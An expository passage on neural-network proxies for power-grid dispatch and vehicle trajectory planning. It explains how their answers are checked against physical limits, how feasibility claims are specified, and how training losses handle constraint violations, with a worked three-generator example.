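# Neural networks in place of optimisation solvers in power dispatch and vehicle planning: how their answers are checked against physical limits

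## The optimisation problems and the networks that stand in for their solvers

An optimisation proxy is a neural network that takes the data of an optimisation problem and returns a proposed solution directly. It replaces a solver, the conventional program that searches for the best solution step by step. Researchers have built proxies for electricity grids, where operators decide every few minutes how much each power station should produce, and for fleets of vehicles, where a planner finds paths from starting points to destinations. Solutions to both problems must respect physical limits: a generator has a maximum output, a power line overheats above a certain load, and a vehicle has a maximum acceleration. A solver accounts for these limits throughout its search, whereas an ordinary neural network learns to produce answers that resemble good ones, and its training does not force them to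 stay within the limits.

### The same problem with new numbers

Both applications have the form of a parametric optimisation problem:

$$\min_{y} \; f(y, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in C(x)$$

Here $x$ is the data that change from one run to the next, $y$ is the decision, $f$ is the cost, and $C(x)$ is the feasible set, meaning every decision that satisfies all the constraints for that $x$. An answer inside $C(x)$ is feasible. An answer's constraint violation is the amount by which it exceeds a limit or misses an equality. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) treats the problem as a function that takes $x$ to the best $y$, and a proxy as an approximation of that function. A network may be able to learn this function because power lines and generators change slowly, so an operator solves nearly the same problem thousands of times with different demands.

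How hard the problem is depends largely on whether it is convex. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside the set, so a disc is convex but its rim alone is not. When the cost and the feasible set are both convex, a feasible answer that no nearby feasible answer improves on is also the best overall, and solvers find it reliably. Without convexity, a solver may stop at an answer that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

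### Dispatching generators: DC-OPF and AC-OPF

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of choosing generator outputs and voltages at least cost within the grid's limits. Economic dispatch is a linear form of it, in which $x$ is the demand at each bus (a node of the grid where generators, loads or lines connect) and $y$ is the output of each generator. Two large American grid operators, MISO in the Midwest and PJM in the east, run a version of it every five minutes, according to *Learning Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2021), which leaves well under a minute for the solve. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Loop-OPF*, write the core of the problem compactly, with $p$ for generation and $d$ for demand at every bus:

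$$\min_{p} \; c(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i = \sum_i d_i, \qquad \underline{p} \le p \le \bar{p}, \qquad -\bar{f} \le S(p-d) \le \bar{f}$$

The equality is the power balance, which requires total generation to match total demand. The first pair of inequalities keeps each generator's output between its minimum and maximum, and the second pair limits the flow on each line. Each entry of the matrix $S$ gives the share of a megawatt injected at one bus that travels over one line, so $S(p-d)$ lists the line flows, and $\bar{f}$ is what each line can carry without overheating. Market versions add further terms, such as spare capacity held in reserve.

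This is DC-OPF, and despite the name the grid it describes carries alternating current. Under alternating current the voltage at each bus oscillates, and two numbers describe the oscillation: its magnitude $|V_i|$ and its angle $\theta_i$, which measures how far the cycle runs ahead of or behind that of a reference bus. Power also has two parts. Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment and has a strong effect on voltages. The full problem, AC-OPF, has to satisfy an equation for each part at every bus, which *Optimal transmission switching and grid reconfiguration for transmission systems via convex relaxations* (2023) gives as

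$$P_i = |V_i| \sum_j |V_j| \left( G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) + B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j) \right)$$

$$Q_i = |V_i| \sum_j |V_j| \left( G_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j) - B_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) \right)$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the net active and reactive power entering the grid at bus $i$, and the constants $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe the electrical properties of the connections. On top of these equations come the engineering limits. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *PGLearn*, a public collection of OPF data sets, list them as the thermal capacity of each line, the largest allowed angle difference across it, upper and lower bounds on each generator's active and reactive output, and upper and lower bounds on each voltage magnitude.

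The sines, cosines and products of voltages make this feasible set non-convex. For example, if a lossless line with $B = 1$ connects two buses whose voltage magnitudes are both fixed at 1, the active power sent over the line is $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle difference between the buses. An angle of 0 degrees with a flow of 0 and an angle of 60 degrees with a flow of 0.866 both satisfy this equation. Their midpoint is an angle of 30 degrees with a flow of 0.433, but the true flow at 30 degrees is 0.5, so the average of these two valid states is not itself valid.

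DC-OPF makes the problem linear and its feasible set convex by fixing every voltage magnitude at 1, ignoring reactive power and losses, and replacing $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$. The flow between two buses becomes $B_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta_j)$. The error from replacing $\sin\theta$ is half a per cent at 10 degrees and nearly 5 per cent at 30 degrees. Klamkin and colleagues note that DC-OPF underlies most electricity markets, and that its assumptions hold mainly for high-voltage transmission grids. An answer that satisfies every DC-OPF constraint may still fail the AC equations, so any claim that a proxy's answer is feasible has to name the problem it is feasible for. Klamkin and colleagues also point out that the standard software for AC-OPF does not guarantee a globally optimal answer, although experience suggests that its answers usually come close.

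### Planning a trajectory

For vehicles, $x$ holds the start and goal of each vehicle and $y$ holds its positions, velocities and accelerations at every time step. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, plan for a whole fleet at once. With position $s$, velocity $v$, acceleration $a$ and a time step of length $h$, each vehicle must obey

$$v[t+1] = v[t] + h\,a[t], \qquad s[t+1] = s[t] + h\,v[t] + \tfrac{h^2}{2}\,a[t]$$

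These equalities are the dynamics, and they play the same role as power balance on the grid, because a plan that violates them describes a motion no vehicle can perform. Other equalities fix the first and last positions at the given start and goal. Inequalities keep positions inside the workspace and limit velocity, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The basic objective is to minimise the sum of squared accelerations, and optional terms favour plans in which the fleet passes through preferred regions or covers more of the workspace. A problem with 15 vehicles and 25 time steps had 2,280 decision variables.

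All of these constraints are linear, so the feasible set is convex even though some of the cost terms are not. Grontas and colleagues leave out collision avoidance, which would make the set non-convex. A vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or right, but the average of those two paths can run into the obstacle.

### A grid with three generators

A small example makes the later methods easier to follow. Three generators serve a demand of 180 MW. The first can produce up to 100 MW at 10 dollars per megawatt-hour, the second up to 80 MW at 20 dollars, and the third up to 60 MW at 50 dollars; each can also run at zero. The first two reach the customers over a single line that carries at most 145 MW, so

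$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 180, \qquad p_1 + p_2 \le 145$$

The balance fixes $p_3$ once $p_1$ and $p_2$ are known, so the feasible set is a flat four-sided figure. A linear cost reaches its minimum at a corner, so comparing the four corners is enough to find it.

| Generator 1 (MW) | Generator 2 (MW) | Generator 3 (MW) | Cost (dollars an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 35 | 3,650 |
| 65 | 80 | 35 | 4,000 |
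| 100 | 20 | 60 | 4,400 |
| 40 | 80 | 60 | 5,000 |

The optimum is (100, 45, 35) MW. The cheapest generator runs at full capacity, the second uses the line's remaining capacity, and the expensive third supplies the demand that the line cannot. Without the line limit, the best dispatch would be (100, 80, 0) MW at 2,600 dollars an hour, but it would send 180 MW through a line limited to 145 MW. Chehade and Zhu report that in real grids, too, violating even one line limit can produce a substantially different dispatch.

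### What a ReLU network computes

Most of the later proofs concern one kind of neural network, built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A layer of such a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and replaces every negative result by zero:

$$h = \max(0, \; Wx + b)$$

The next layer does the same to $h$, and the last layer usually leaves out the maximum. Training adjusts the weights and constants. For their main test problems, Grontas and colleagues used networks with two such layers of 200 units each.

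For the three-generator grid one can write down a suitable network by hand. Let $D$ be the total demand and take three units:

$$r_1 = \max(0, 100 - D), \qquad r_2 = \max(0, D - 100), \qquad r_3 = \max(0, D - 145)$$

The outputs $p_1 = 100 - r_1$, $p_2 = r_2 - r_3$ and $p_3 = r_3$ are then the optimal dispatch for every demand from 0 to 205 MW, the most this grid can serve. At 180 MW the ReLU units output 0, 80 and 35, so the dispatch is (100, 45, 35). When costs and constraints are linear, the optimal dispatch is a piecewise linear function of demand, with a kink wherever a new limit begins to bind. A ReLU network also computes a piecewise linear function, so its form is rarely the obstacle on a problem of this type. However, training has to find the right weights from examples, and does so only approximately.

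The straight pieces also let a solver represent a trained network exactly. Each unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, putting out zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula, so the solver needs only linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable per unit. *Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (2026) uses this encoding to place a network inside a dispatch problem, where it replaces the nonlinear voltage equations. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) describes a use more relevant here, which is to turn the network into an optimisation problem and search a whole region of inputs for the network's worst output. The search takes more computation as the number of units whose state is not already known grows, and 400 such units allow up to $2^{400}$ combinations.

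### Why operators want the speed

A conventional solver already handles a single dispatch within its five-minute slot, but studies that require many dispatches need a faster method. Wind, solar power and changing demand make the next day uncertain, and operators would like to know in real time how likely a shortage or an overloaded line is. To find out, they simulate the day under many weather and demand scenarios. Each scenario takes 288 dispatches, one for every five minutes of 24 hours, and Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2023), in *Real-Time Risk Analysis with Optimization Proxies*, stress that these have to run in sequence.

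According to Van Hentenryck, a scenario takes about 15 minutes with a solver and about 5 seconds with a proxy. A thousand scenarios, run one after another, would take more than ten days with the solver and under an hour and a half with the proxy. The gap widens when many independent problems can run together on a graphics processor. On a test grid of 30,000 buses, the commercial solver Gurobi averaged 4.7 seconds per dispatch, while simple networks processed a batch of 256 in about 10 milliseconds. For AC-OPF, which is harder to solve, IEEE Power & Energy Magazine reports a speed-up of up to 1,000 times.

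Fleet planners also need speed, because starts, goals and obstacles change while the vehicles are moving, and a late plan is useless. On a standard benchmark with 1,000 variables and a non-convex cost, which was not a fleet problem, Grontas and colleagues measured a median of 10.2 seconds for a conventional solver and 6.3 milliseconds for their proxy. Solving 1,024 such problems took the solver almost three hours and the proxy 0.28 seconds. But on a convex problem with 100 variables, a specialised solver took 1.9 milliseconds and the proxy took 5.5, so a planner with one small convex problem at a time has little reason to replace the solver.

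### Why a small error can break a limit

Suppose training almost reproduces the hand-built network but places one kink at 146 MW instead of 145 MW. For a demand of 180 MW, the answer becomes (100, 46, 34). The three outputs are off by two thirds of a megawatt on average, which would count as excellent by most measures of prediction error. But the line now carries 146 MW, above its limit of 145 MW, at every demand from 146 MW upwards.

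In an optimal dispatch, cheap generators run at full output and useful lines fill to capacity, because stopping short of a limit would usually cost money. *Synergizing Machine Learning and Optimization* (Chen, 2024) simulated a year of market dispatches on the French transmission grid and counted the conventional generators that ended up exactly on a limit. The median share was close to 40 per cent at the minimum and 20 per cent at the maximum in January, and around 45 and 20 per cent in August. A prediction whose errors fall evenly on either side of the optimum would break each of these limits about half the time. If the errors were independent, a prediction with 20 such limits to meet would satisfy all of them about once in a million tries.

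Limits on single generators are easy to enforce, since a designer can squash each output into its allowed range. Power balance is harder because it is an equality, so an error in either direction violates it. Van Hentenryck reports that plain networks with the generator limits built in met the power balance in none of the test cases, which covered six grids of 300 to 30,000 buses with 5,000 cases each. Speed also makes accuracy harder to achieve. *GENCO* (2026), which presents a neural solver for grid analysis, notes that fast inference restricts how complicated a mapping the network can learn, and that small prediction errors can grow into worse feasibility and higher cost.

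Whether a proxy's errors matter depends on how its answers are used. *Learning Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* proposes its proxy for risk studies, not for clearing the market. Small errors in single predictions are acceptable in these studies because the predictions are combined into aggregate figures. An operator who sends a dispatch to real generators cannot rely on that averaging.

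Suppose a trained network returns (70, 65, 15) for the three-generator problem. Each generator is within its own limit, and the line carries 135 MW, below its limit of 145 MW. But the outputs add up to 150 MW, which is 30 MW short of demand. The answer costs 2,750 dollars an hour, and it is 900 dollars cheaper than the true optimum only because it doesn't meet the full demand. A repair formula applied after the network can supply the missing power, and the cost of the repaired answer is what should be compared with the optimum of 3,650 dollars.

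## Stating which limits must hold, and for which inputs

The meaning of a feasibility claim depends on five choices, which have to be stated first: the physical model, which limits are hard and which are soft, the numerical tolerance, the inputs the claim covers, and what the proxy should do when no feasible answer exists. Two groups that make these choices differently can both report 100 per cent feasibility and mean different things by it.

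### The physical model

DC-OPF ignores losses, which is enough to make its answers infeasible under the AC equations. Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, proves this by adding up the power balance over all buses. In the DC equations, the power entering one end of a line equals the power leaving the other, so the flows cancel and total generation equals total demand. In the AC equations, every line that carries power loses some of it as heat, so total generation must exceed total demand, and no set of generator outputs can meet both conditions. This argument doesn't apply to DC models that include an estimate of the losses, as MISO's does.

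In operation, one generator (the slack generator) makes up the difference, and the choice of generator can determine whether the limits hold. Suppose the three-generator grid loses 3 MW at its optimal dispatch of (100, 45, 35). If generator 3 is the slack, it rises to 38 MW and every limit still holds. If generator 2 is the slack, it rises to 48 MW and the line carries 148 MW, above its limit of 145 MW. If generator 1 is the slack, it would have to produce 103 MW, which is more than it can.

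Engineers use a power flow calculation to turn a dispatch into a full AC state. They fix the voltage at each generator and the active output of every generator except the slack, then solve the AC equations for everything else. The calculation enforces the equations but not the limits. In *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* (2025), Van Boven and Baker ran it on 10,000 samples for each of three test grids, starting from DC-OPF dispatches. Voltages and reactive power both stayed within their limits in 4.5 per cent of the samples on the 14-bus grid, and in none on the 57-bus and 300-bus grids. They did not check line limits, which could only have lowered these rates. A standard option that holds reactive power at its limits raised the rate to 47.6 per cent on the 14-bus grid and 13.7 per cent on the 57-bus grid, but left it at zero on the 300-bus grid. Enforcing the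 reactive limits can also make other violations more frequent, as it did for active-power and voltage limits in *Inexact Convex Relaxations for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2019).

The best evidence on the size of the violations comes from a 6,705-bus model of the French transmission grid. In *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses for DC-based Optimal Power Flow*, Zhao, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2021) solved DC-OPF with and without a linear estimate of line losses, and ran a power flow on each answer.

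| Limit | Violations, losses ignored | Violations, losses estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Generator active power | 1, of 1,495 MW | 1, of 100 MW |
| Generator reactive power | 5, up to 156 Mvar | 5, up to 156 Mvar |
| Voltage magnitude | 413, up to 5% of nominal | 403, up to 5% of nominal |
| Line capacity | 10, up to 1,837 MVA | 9, up to 18 MVA |

The very large overloads come from the missing losses, which the slack generator had to supply in full through the lines next to it. Estimating the losses nearly eliminates these very large overloads, but it barely improves the voltages, because a DC model contains no voltages to limit. Many lines can also still be overloaded. On a test grid with 4,661 buses, Zhao and colleagues counted 196 overloaded lines without the estimate and 177 with it.

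Even the line limit differs between the two models. A DC model limits only active power $P$, while an AC model usually limits apparent power, $\sqrt{P^2+Q^2}$, where $Q$ is reactive power. Apparent power is measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). A line rated at 145 MVA that carries 145 MW is exactly at its limit in a DC model. If it also carries 40 Mvar of reactive power, its apparent power is about 150 MVA, so it is overloaded.

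A specification should also state at what stage violations are measured. *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow* (2026) measures generator violations on the network's own output for DC-OPF, but after a power flow for AC-OPF. A power flow may fail to find a solution, and *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of learned OPF methods, computes its AC figures only over the samples where it succeeds. For one method on the 300-bus grid, that was 3.3 per cent of the samples, so its violation score leaves out nearly all of its answers. Counting a failed power flow as a failed answer would avoid this.

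### Hard limits and soft limits

A hard limit must hold, while a soft limit may be exceeded at a price added to the cost. Large-scale dispatch models often make the line limits soft. They give each line $e$ an overflow variable $\xi_e$, the number of megawatts above its limit, and charge $M$ dollars for each:

$$\min_{p,\,\xi} \; c(p) + M \sum_e \xi_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\bar{f} - \xi \le S(p-d) \le \bar{f} + \xi, \qquad \xi \ge 0$$

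Making the line limit soft leaves the power balance and the generator limits unchanged. The problem then has a feasible answer even when the lines are too small for the demand, which matters because a market that clears every five minutes needs an answer every time. At a demand of 210 MW, for example, the three-generator grid has no feasible answer under a hard line limit, although the generators could produce 240 MW in total. With the soft limit, the answer is (100, 50, 60), which puts 150 MW on the line.

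The penalty prices determine which limit is violated first. *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) bases its penalties on MISO's values: 1,500 dollars per megawatt of line overload, 1,100 for missing reserve and 3,500 for a power imbalance. At these prices, the 5 MW overload in the example brings the total cost to 12,500 dollars an hour. Keeping the line at 145 MW and leaving 5 MW of demand unserved would bring it to 22,400, so the overload is cheaper.

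Models differ in which limits they treat as soft. Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck keep the power balance, the reserve requirement and the generator limits hard, and allow only the line limits to be violated. This also lets a simple repair formula restore every hard limit. In MISO's real-time market, according to Zhao and colleagues, the balance and the reserve requirement are soft as well. Van Hentenryck calls a version with hard line limits DC-OPF. "Feasible for economic dispatch" can therefore be a much weaker claim than "feasible for DC-OPF".

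An exact solver overloads a line only when the alternatives cost more. At 180 MW, moving a megawatt from generator 2 to generator 3 costs 30 dollars, while a megawatt of overload costs 1,500, so the optimum respects the limit. A proxy may still exceed it. For example, the slightly wrong dispatch (100, 46, 34) overloads the line by 1 MW but is fully feasible under the soft formulation. Its generation cost is 3,620 dollars, slightly below the optimum of 3,650, and the penalty raises the total to 5,120. The resulting optimality gap of 40 per cent reveals the overload, provided that the gap includes the penalty. On a large grid, the gap may be too small to reveal an overload. If the dispatch costs 2 million dollars an hour, a 10 MW overload adds only 0.75 per cent, so a proxy with an average gap below 1 per cent could produce such overloads regularly. A reviewer therefore needs to see the overloads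 in megawatts, as well as the feasibility rate and the gap.

### Surviving the loss of a line or generator

The limits described so far apply to a grid with all its equipment working. Operators also want the grid to keep operating after the loss of any single line or generator, a requirement known as N-1 security. Each possible loss is called a contingency, and the same limits must also hold for each one.

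In the model that Van Hentenryck sets out, the remaining generators respond automatically when generator $k$ fails. Generator $i$ moves from $p_i$ to

$$p_i^{(k)} = \min\left(p_i + n_k\,\gamma_i\,(\bar{p}_i - \underline{p}_i), \; \bar{p}_i\right)$$

where $\gamma_i$ sets how strongly it responds and $n_k$, between 0 and 1, is a signal common to all generators. The new outputs must again meet demand. When line $k$ fails, its flow $f_k$ moves to the other lines at once, and line $e$ then carries $f_e + L_{ek} f_k$, where $L_{ek}$ is the share that it picks up. For example, a line rated at 145 MW and carrying 120 MW looks safe. But if a neighbouring line with 100 MW fails and 40 per cent of that flow shifts over, it has to carry 160 MW.

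The number of checks grows quickly. Van Hentenryck's largest case has 9,037 lines, 657 generator contingencies and 6,474 line contingencies. With the intact grid, that makes 7,132 situations and about 64 million line flows, each with a limit in both directions. These limits make up nearly all of the problem's 130.7 million constraints. A specialised solver took an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes to solve one instance. The line limits in this model are soft too, both before and after a contingency.

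Many dispatch models replace this with a reserve requirement, a minimum amount of spare generating capacity. Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck set it between 100 and 200 per cent of the largest generator's size. That covers the missing energy when a generator fails, but it doesn't establish that the lines can deliver the reserve to where it is needed. Readers can't tell from the label "security-constrained" which contingencies a model covers, so a specification should list them. Zhao and colleagues, for example, included only the loss of the largest generator, to keep their AC version solvable.

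No dispatch makes the three-generator grid N-1 secure at a demand of 180 MW. Without generator 1, the other two can produce only 140 MW, and without the line, only generator 3 can supply the customers, up to 60 MW.

### Tolerance in physical units

Computers work with rounded numbers, so even a solver accepts small violations. Power engineers usually state them in per unit, as a fraction of a fixed base. On a base of 100 MW, a violation of 0.001 per unit is 0.1 MW. The same 0.001 means something else if the author has divided by another quantity:

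| 0.001 as a fraction of | Physical size |
|---|---|
| a 100 MW base | 0.1 MW |
| the rating of the 145 MW line | 0.145 MW |
| total demand on a French test grid, 96.6 GW | 97 MW |
| the nominal voltage of a 400 kV line | 0.4 kV |

A mismatch of 0.1 MW is trivial on a transmission grid, whereas 97 MW is the output of a small power station. Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck count a constraint as violated when the error exceeds 0.0001 per unit, which is 0.01 MW (10 kW) on a 100 MW base. This tolerance is a hundred times looser than a solver's default, but an error of 10 kW does no physical harm.

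A tolerance is only useful if it applies to each limit separately and has a unit. Averages and rescaled scores hide more than a loose tolerance does. Liu and colleagues take the largest violation in each sample and then average over the samples. For lines, a result of 0.01 could mean a 1 per cent overload in every sample, or a line at twice its rating in one sample out of a hundred. Their composite score then adds generator violations in per unit to line overloads as a share of the rating, so the sum has no physical unit. *LUMINA* (2026) divides its main violation score by the square root of the number of buses to make grids comparable. A single mismatch of 100 MW would therefore add 0.1 to the score on a 100-bus grid but 0.01 on a 10,000-bus grid. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (Chen, Knueven and Jones, 2026) reports an average violation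 of the order of 0.0001 for the fast version of its method. Across 10,000 limits, an average of that size could come from one violation of 1 per unit, or 100 MW.

### The input region

The input region is the set of inputs for which someone claims the guarantee. Researchers often describe how they drew their test cases instead of stating this region. Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck multiply all demands by a common factor between 80 and 120 per cent, and then each demand by its own random factor with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, so the demands rise and fall almost together. A region that allows every demand to lie anywhere between 80 and 120 per cent also contains the case where half the demands are at 80 per cent and half at 120. Each of those demands would be about four standard deviations from the common factor, so on a grid with hundreds of loads the sampling would practically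 never produce this case. A test on sampled cases supports a claim about inputs drawn the same way, but gives little evidence about the whole region.

The sampling may also leave out the hardest inputs. Liu and colleagues attempted 50,000 load patterns per grid and kept those for which the solver found a feasible answer. In tests of a related method, Van Hentenryck narrowed the load range for one grid because that grid was already congested. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean the results apply only to inputs that have a feasible answer, and an operator doesn't know in advance whether an input has one.

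The region's description should also include everything that stays fixed: generator limits, line ratings, costs and the layout of the grid. Liu and colleagues trained networks on a 118-bus grid under typical conditions and tested them on a heavily loaded version with different operating limits. The prediction error of a plain network rose from 0.711 to 78.020 per cent for DC-OPF, and from 0.306 to 87.063 per cent for AC-OPF. The network received only the demands as input, so its predictions could not reflect the new limits. When the researchers kept the limits and roughly doubled the spread of the loads, the errors, violations and cost gaps typically grew only two- or threefold.

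### When no feasible answer exists

A network returns numbers for any input, including one for which no feasible dispatch exists. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that every input in the region has a feasible answer. The assumption is mild because the line limits are soft, so the generators only need enough total capacity to meet demand.

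Another way is to return the least bad answer. If demand exceeds total capacity, the method of Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck sets every generator to its maximum, which makes the shortage as small as possible. On the three-generator grid, a demand of 250 MW would give (100, 80, 60), which is 10 MW short and puts 180 MW on the line. This may be useful in a risk study, but only if the method flags the answer as infeasible. Flagging takes little computation in their version of the problem, because the repaired answer misses the reserve requirement exactly when no feasible answer exists.

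AC-OPF has no such test, so when a solver fails, the problem may be infeasible or the solver may have missed a feasible answer. In the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, a solver used to correct a network's answers on the 300-bus grid failed on 108 of 1,000 test samples, all of which had a feasible answer. When the problem is infeasible, the solver and the learned methods tend to return different points with similar violations, according to *Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (2026). Comparing the costs of those points means little, so a reviewer should leave such cases out of the average optimality gap and count them separately.

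### A specification for the three-generator grid

The choices for the small example fit in a short table. A specification for vehicles would also need entries for collisions and for the limits between time steps.

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Physical model | DC without losses; check the proxy's final output directly |
| Hard limits | Total generation equals demand; generator 1 from 0 to 100 MW, generator 2 from 0 to 80 MW, generator 3 from 0 to 60 MW; generators 1 and 2 together at most 145 MW |
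| Soft limits | None |
| Contingencies | None; the grid is not N-1 secure above 60 MW |
| Tolerance | 0.01 MW on each limit separately (0.0001 per unit on a 100 MW base) |
| Input region | Every total demand from 100 to 200 MW |
| Fixed data | Generator limits, line limit, costs and layout |
| No feasible answer | Cannot occur inside the region; outside it, return no dispatch and alert the operator |

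The hand-built ReLU network meets this specification at every demand in the region. The version with the misplaced kink fails at every demand above 145.01 MW, which is more than half of the region, and its 1 MW overload is a hundred times the tolerance. That version would pass if the reviewer moved the line limit to the row for soft limits.

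## Training the network and testing it on sampled cases

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how bad its answers are on sampled inputs. Developers of proxies mostly use four kinds of loss, which differ in whether they need a solver to find the right answers first and in how they treat constraint violations.

### Four ways to train

Supervised learning copies a solver. The solver finds the best answer $y_i$ for each of $n$ sampled inputs $x_i$, and training moves the network's answers $\hat{y}_i$ towards them:

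$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \lVert \hat{y}_i - y_i \rVert$$

This loss has no weights to tune, but it needs solved examples, which take time to produce. Chen solved 50,000 dispatch problems for each of six grids. Solving them on a single processor thread took 12 minutes for a 300-bus grid and 63 hours for a 30,000-bus grid. Training a plain network on the larger grid took 25 minutes. The loss also treats errors of the same size alike, so an extra megawatt on a line with spare capacity counts as much as one that overloads a line.

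Penalised training adds a charge for violations:

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left( \lVert \hat{y}_i - y_i \rVert + \lambda\, v(\hat{y}_i, x_i) \right)$$

Here $v$ is the size of the violation and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. Chen's version penalised power imbalance, missing reserve and overloaded lines. Including the penalty for overloaded lines made the networks more accurate, even though the line limits in that problem are soft. Training still requires solved examples, and the developer has to find a good $\lambda$ by trial. Chen tried three values between 0.00001 and 0.001, and each one takes a full training run.

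The Lagrangian method adjusts the weights during training. Each group of constraints $k$ has its own weight, called a multiplier, and after each round of training the multiplier rises in proportion to the average violation that remains:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + \rho \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_i v_k(\hat{y}_i, x_i)$$

The developer now chooses the step size $\rho$ instead of the weights. Because an average violation is never negative, the multipliers can only rise. A network practically never satisfies an equality such as the power balance exactly, so the multiplier for that constraint keeps growing throughout training. According to Van Hentenryck, the method reduces violations, sometimes substantially, but the networks still almost always violate constraints on new inputs.

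Self-supervised training does without solved examples and minimises the cost $f$ itself:

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left( f(\hat{y}_i, x_i) + \lambda\, v(\hat{y}_i, x_i) \right)$$

Self-supervised training needs only inputs, so it avoids the 63 hours of solving, and Chen's plain network for the 30,000-bus grid trained in 38 minutes. Measuring the optimality gap afterwards still requires a solver. The violation term matters more here than in supervised training, because without it the cheapest dispatch is to generate nothing. Chen found that the conflict between lowering cost and staying feasible makes self-supervised training hard to stabilise on large grids. It can also take many more passes through the data. In the AC-OPF benchmark of Liu and colleagues, self-supervised networks trained for 2,500 to 3,000 passes, while the Lagrangian network trained for 80.

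Other losses build on these four by using proved worst-case bounds, tightened limits, or the gap between an answer's cost and a proved lower bound on the best cost.

### Why a penalty gives no guarantee on a new input

If the penalty for violating a constraint is too small, the dispatch with the lowest training loss can be infeasible. In the three-generator grid, the last 35 MW of a 180 MW demand come from generator 3 at 50 dollars per megawatt. Suppose a self-supervised loss adds a penalty of 40 dollars for each missing megawatt, and the line limit holds. The dispatch with the lowest loss is then (100, 45, 0), with 1,900 dollars in generation costs and 1,400 in penalties. This total is 350 dollars less than the cost of the feasible optimum. With any penalty above 50 dollars per megawatt, the feasible optimum has the lowest loss. But if the penalty is proportional to the square of the shortfall,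 no finite weight $\lambda$ eliminates the shortfall completely. The dispatch with the lowest loss is short by $25/\lambda$ MW, so staying within a tolerance of 0.01 MW requires a weight of at least 2,500.

Grontas and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with model predictive control, a method that plans several steps ahead. A point moves in a plane by at most 1 unit per step in each coordinate, and must stay inside a square that runs from −10 to 10 in each coordinate. The cost is the sum of the squared distance to a target and the squared size of each move. The target is at (3, −12), 2 units outside the square, so the cost pulls every plan towards a violation. They trained a network to plan from any starting point by minimising the cost plus $\lambda$ times the largest violations, for two values of $\lambda$. With the larger $\lambda$ the plans kept to the limits but had a higher cost, and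 the smaller $\lambda$ failed to enforce the limits. The comparison appears as a plot without numbers, so the size of the effect is unclear. The same network with a projection layer, which replaces its answer with the nearest feasible point, met the constraints to within 0.001 on all 1,000 test starts, at an average cost 0.02 per cent above the optimum.

One penalty weight can't suit every starting point the network takes as input, probably because the number of steps a plan spends at the edge of the square depends on where it starts. Moving outwards from the edge by a small distance $\varepsilon$ lowers the squared distance to the target by about $4\varepsilon$ at each step. Ignoring the objective's term for the moves, a plan with $n$ steps at the edge lowers the objective by about $4n\varepsilon$ in total, while the penalty adds only $\lambda\varepsilon$ because it depends on the largest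 violation alone. A weight of $\lambda = 20$ is therefore enough for a plan with four steps at the edge but too small for a plan with six.

Even when the weight is high enough that no violation lowers the loss, the network can still violate limits on new inputs, because training evaluates the loss only at the sampled ones. Suppose every training sample for the three-generator grid has a demand between 100 and 144 MW. The rule $(100, D-100, 0)$ is optimal for all of them and violates nothing, so it has the lowest possible loss at any weight. But when demand is 180 MW, the rule sends 180 MW through a line rated at 145 MW. The same problem can occur on a smaller scale in the gaps between samples. Training also stops near the minimum of an average, so small violations remain even on the training inputs.

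Chen's plain networks were trained with a penalty for power imbalance in their loss, but they did not meet the power balance on any test case. Their typical imbalance ranged from 50 MW on the 300-bus grid to 722 MW on a 9,241-bus grid, assuming a base of 100 MW. Each figure is about 0.2 per cent of its grid's reference demand, which is very good for a regression, but 722 MW is the output of a large power station.

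### Drawing the demand cases

Grid operators can share little of their data, so researchers usually start from a public snapshot with one demand value per load and vary those values. The simplest way is to vary each load independently. *OPFData* (Lovett, Zgubič and colleagues, 2024), a collection from Google DeepMind, multiplies every active and reactive load by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. It contains 20 datasets of 300,000 solved AC-OPF problems each, covering ten grids of 14 to 13,659 buses. Half of the datasets keep the grid intact, and in the other half each example lacks one generator, line or transformer. The standard split uses 270,000 examples for training, 15,000 for validation (choosing between versions of a network) and 15,000 for testing.

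When each load is multiplied by its own independent random factor, the changes mostly cancel in the total. A factor drawn uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2 has a standard deviation of 11.5 per cent, and for $n$ loads of equal size the standard deviation of total demand is $11.5/\sqrt{n}$ per cent. For a European test grid with 1,354 buses and 673 loads, this would be 0.44 per cent, so nearly all samples would have a total demand within 1.3 per cent of the snapshot. Unequal loads widen the range somewhat. Klamkin and colleagues plotted the totals for this grid and found the same narrow range. They conclude that networks trained on such data can be expected to work only in a small range of total demand.

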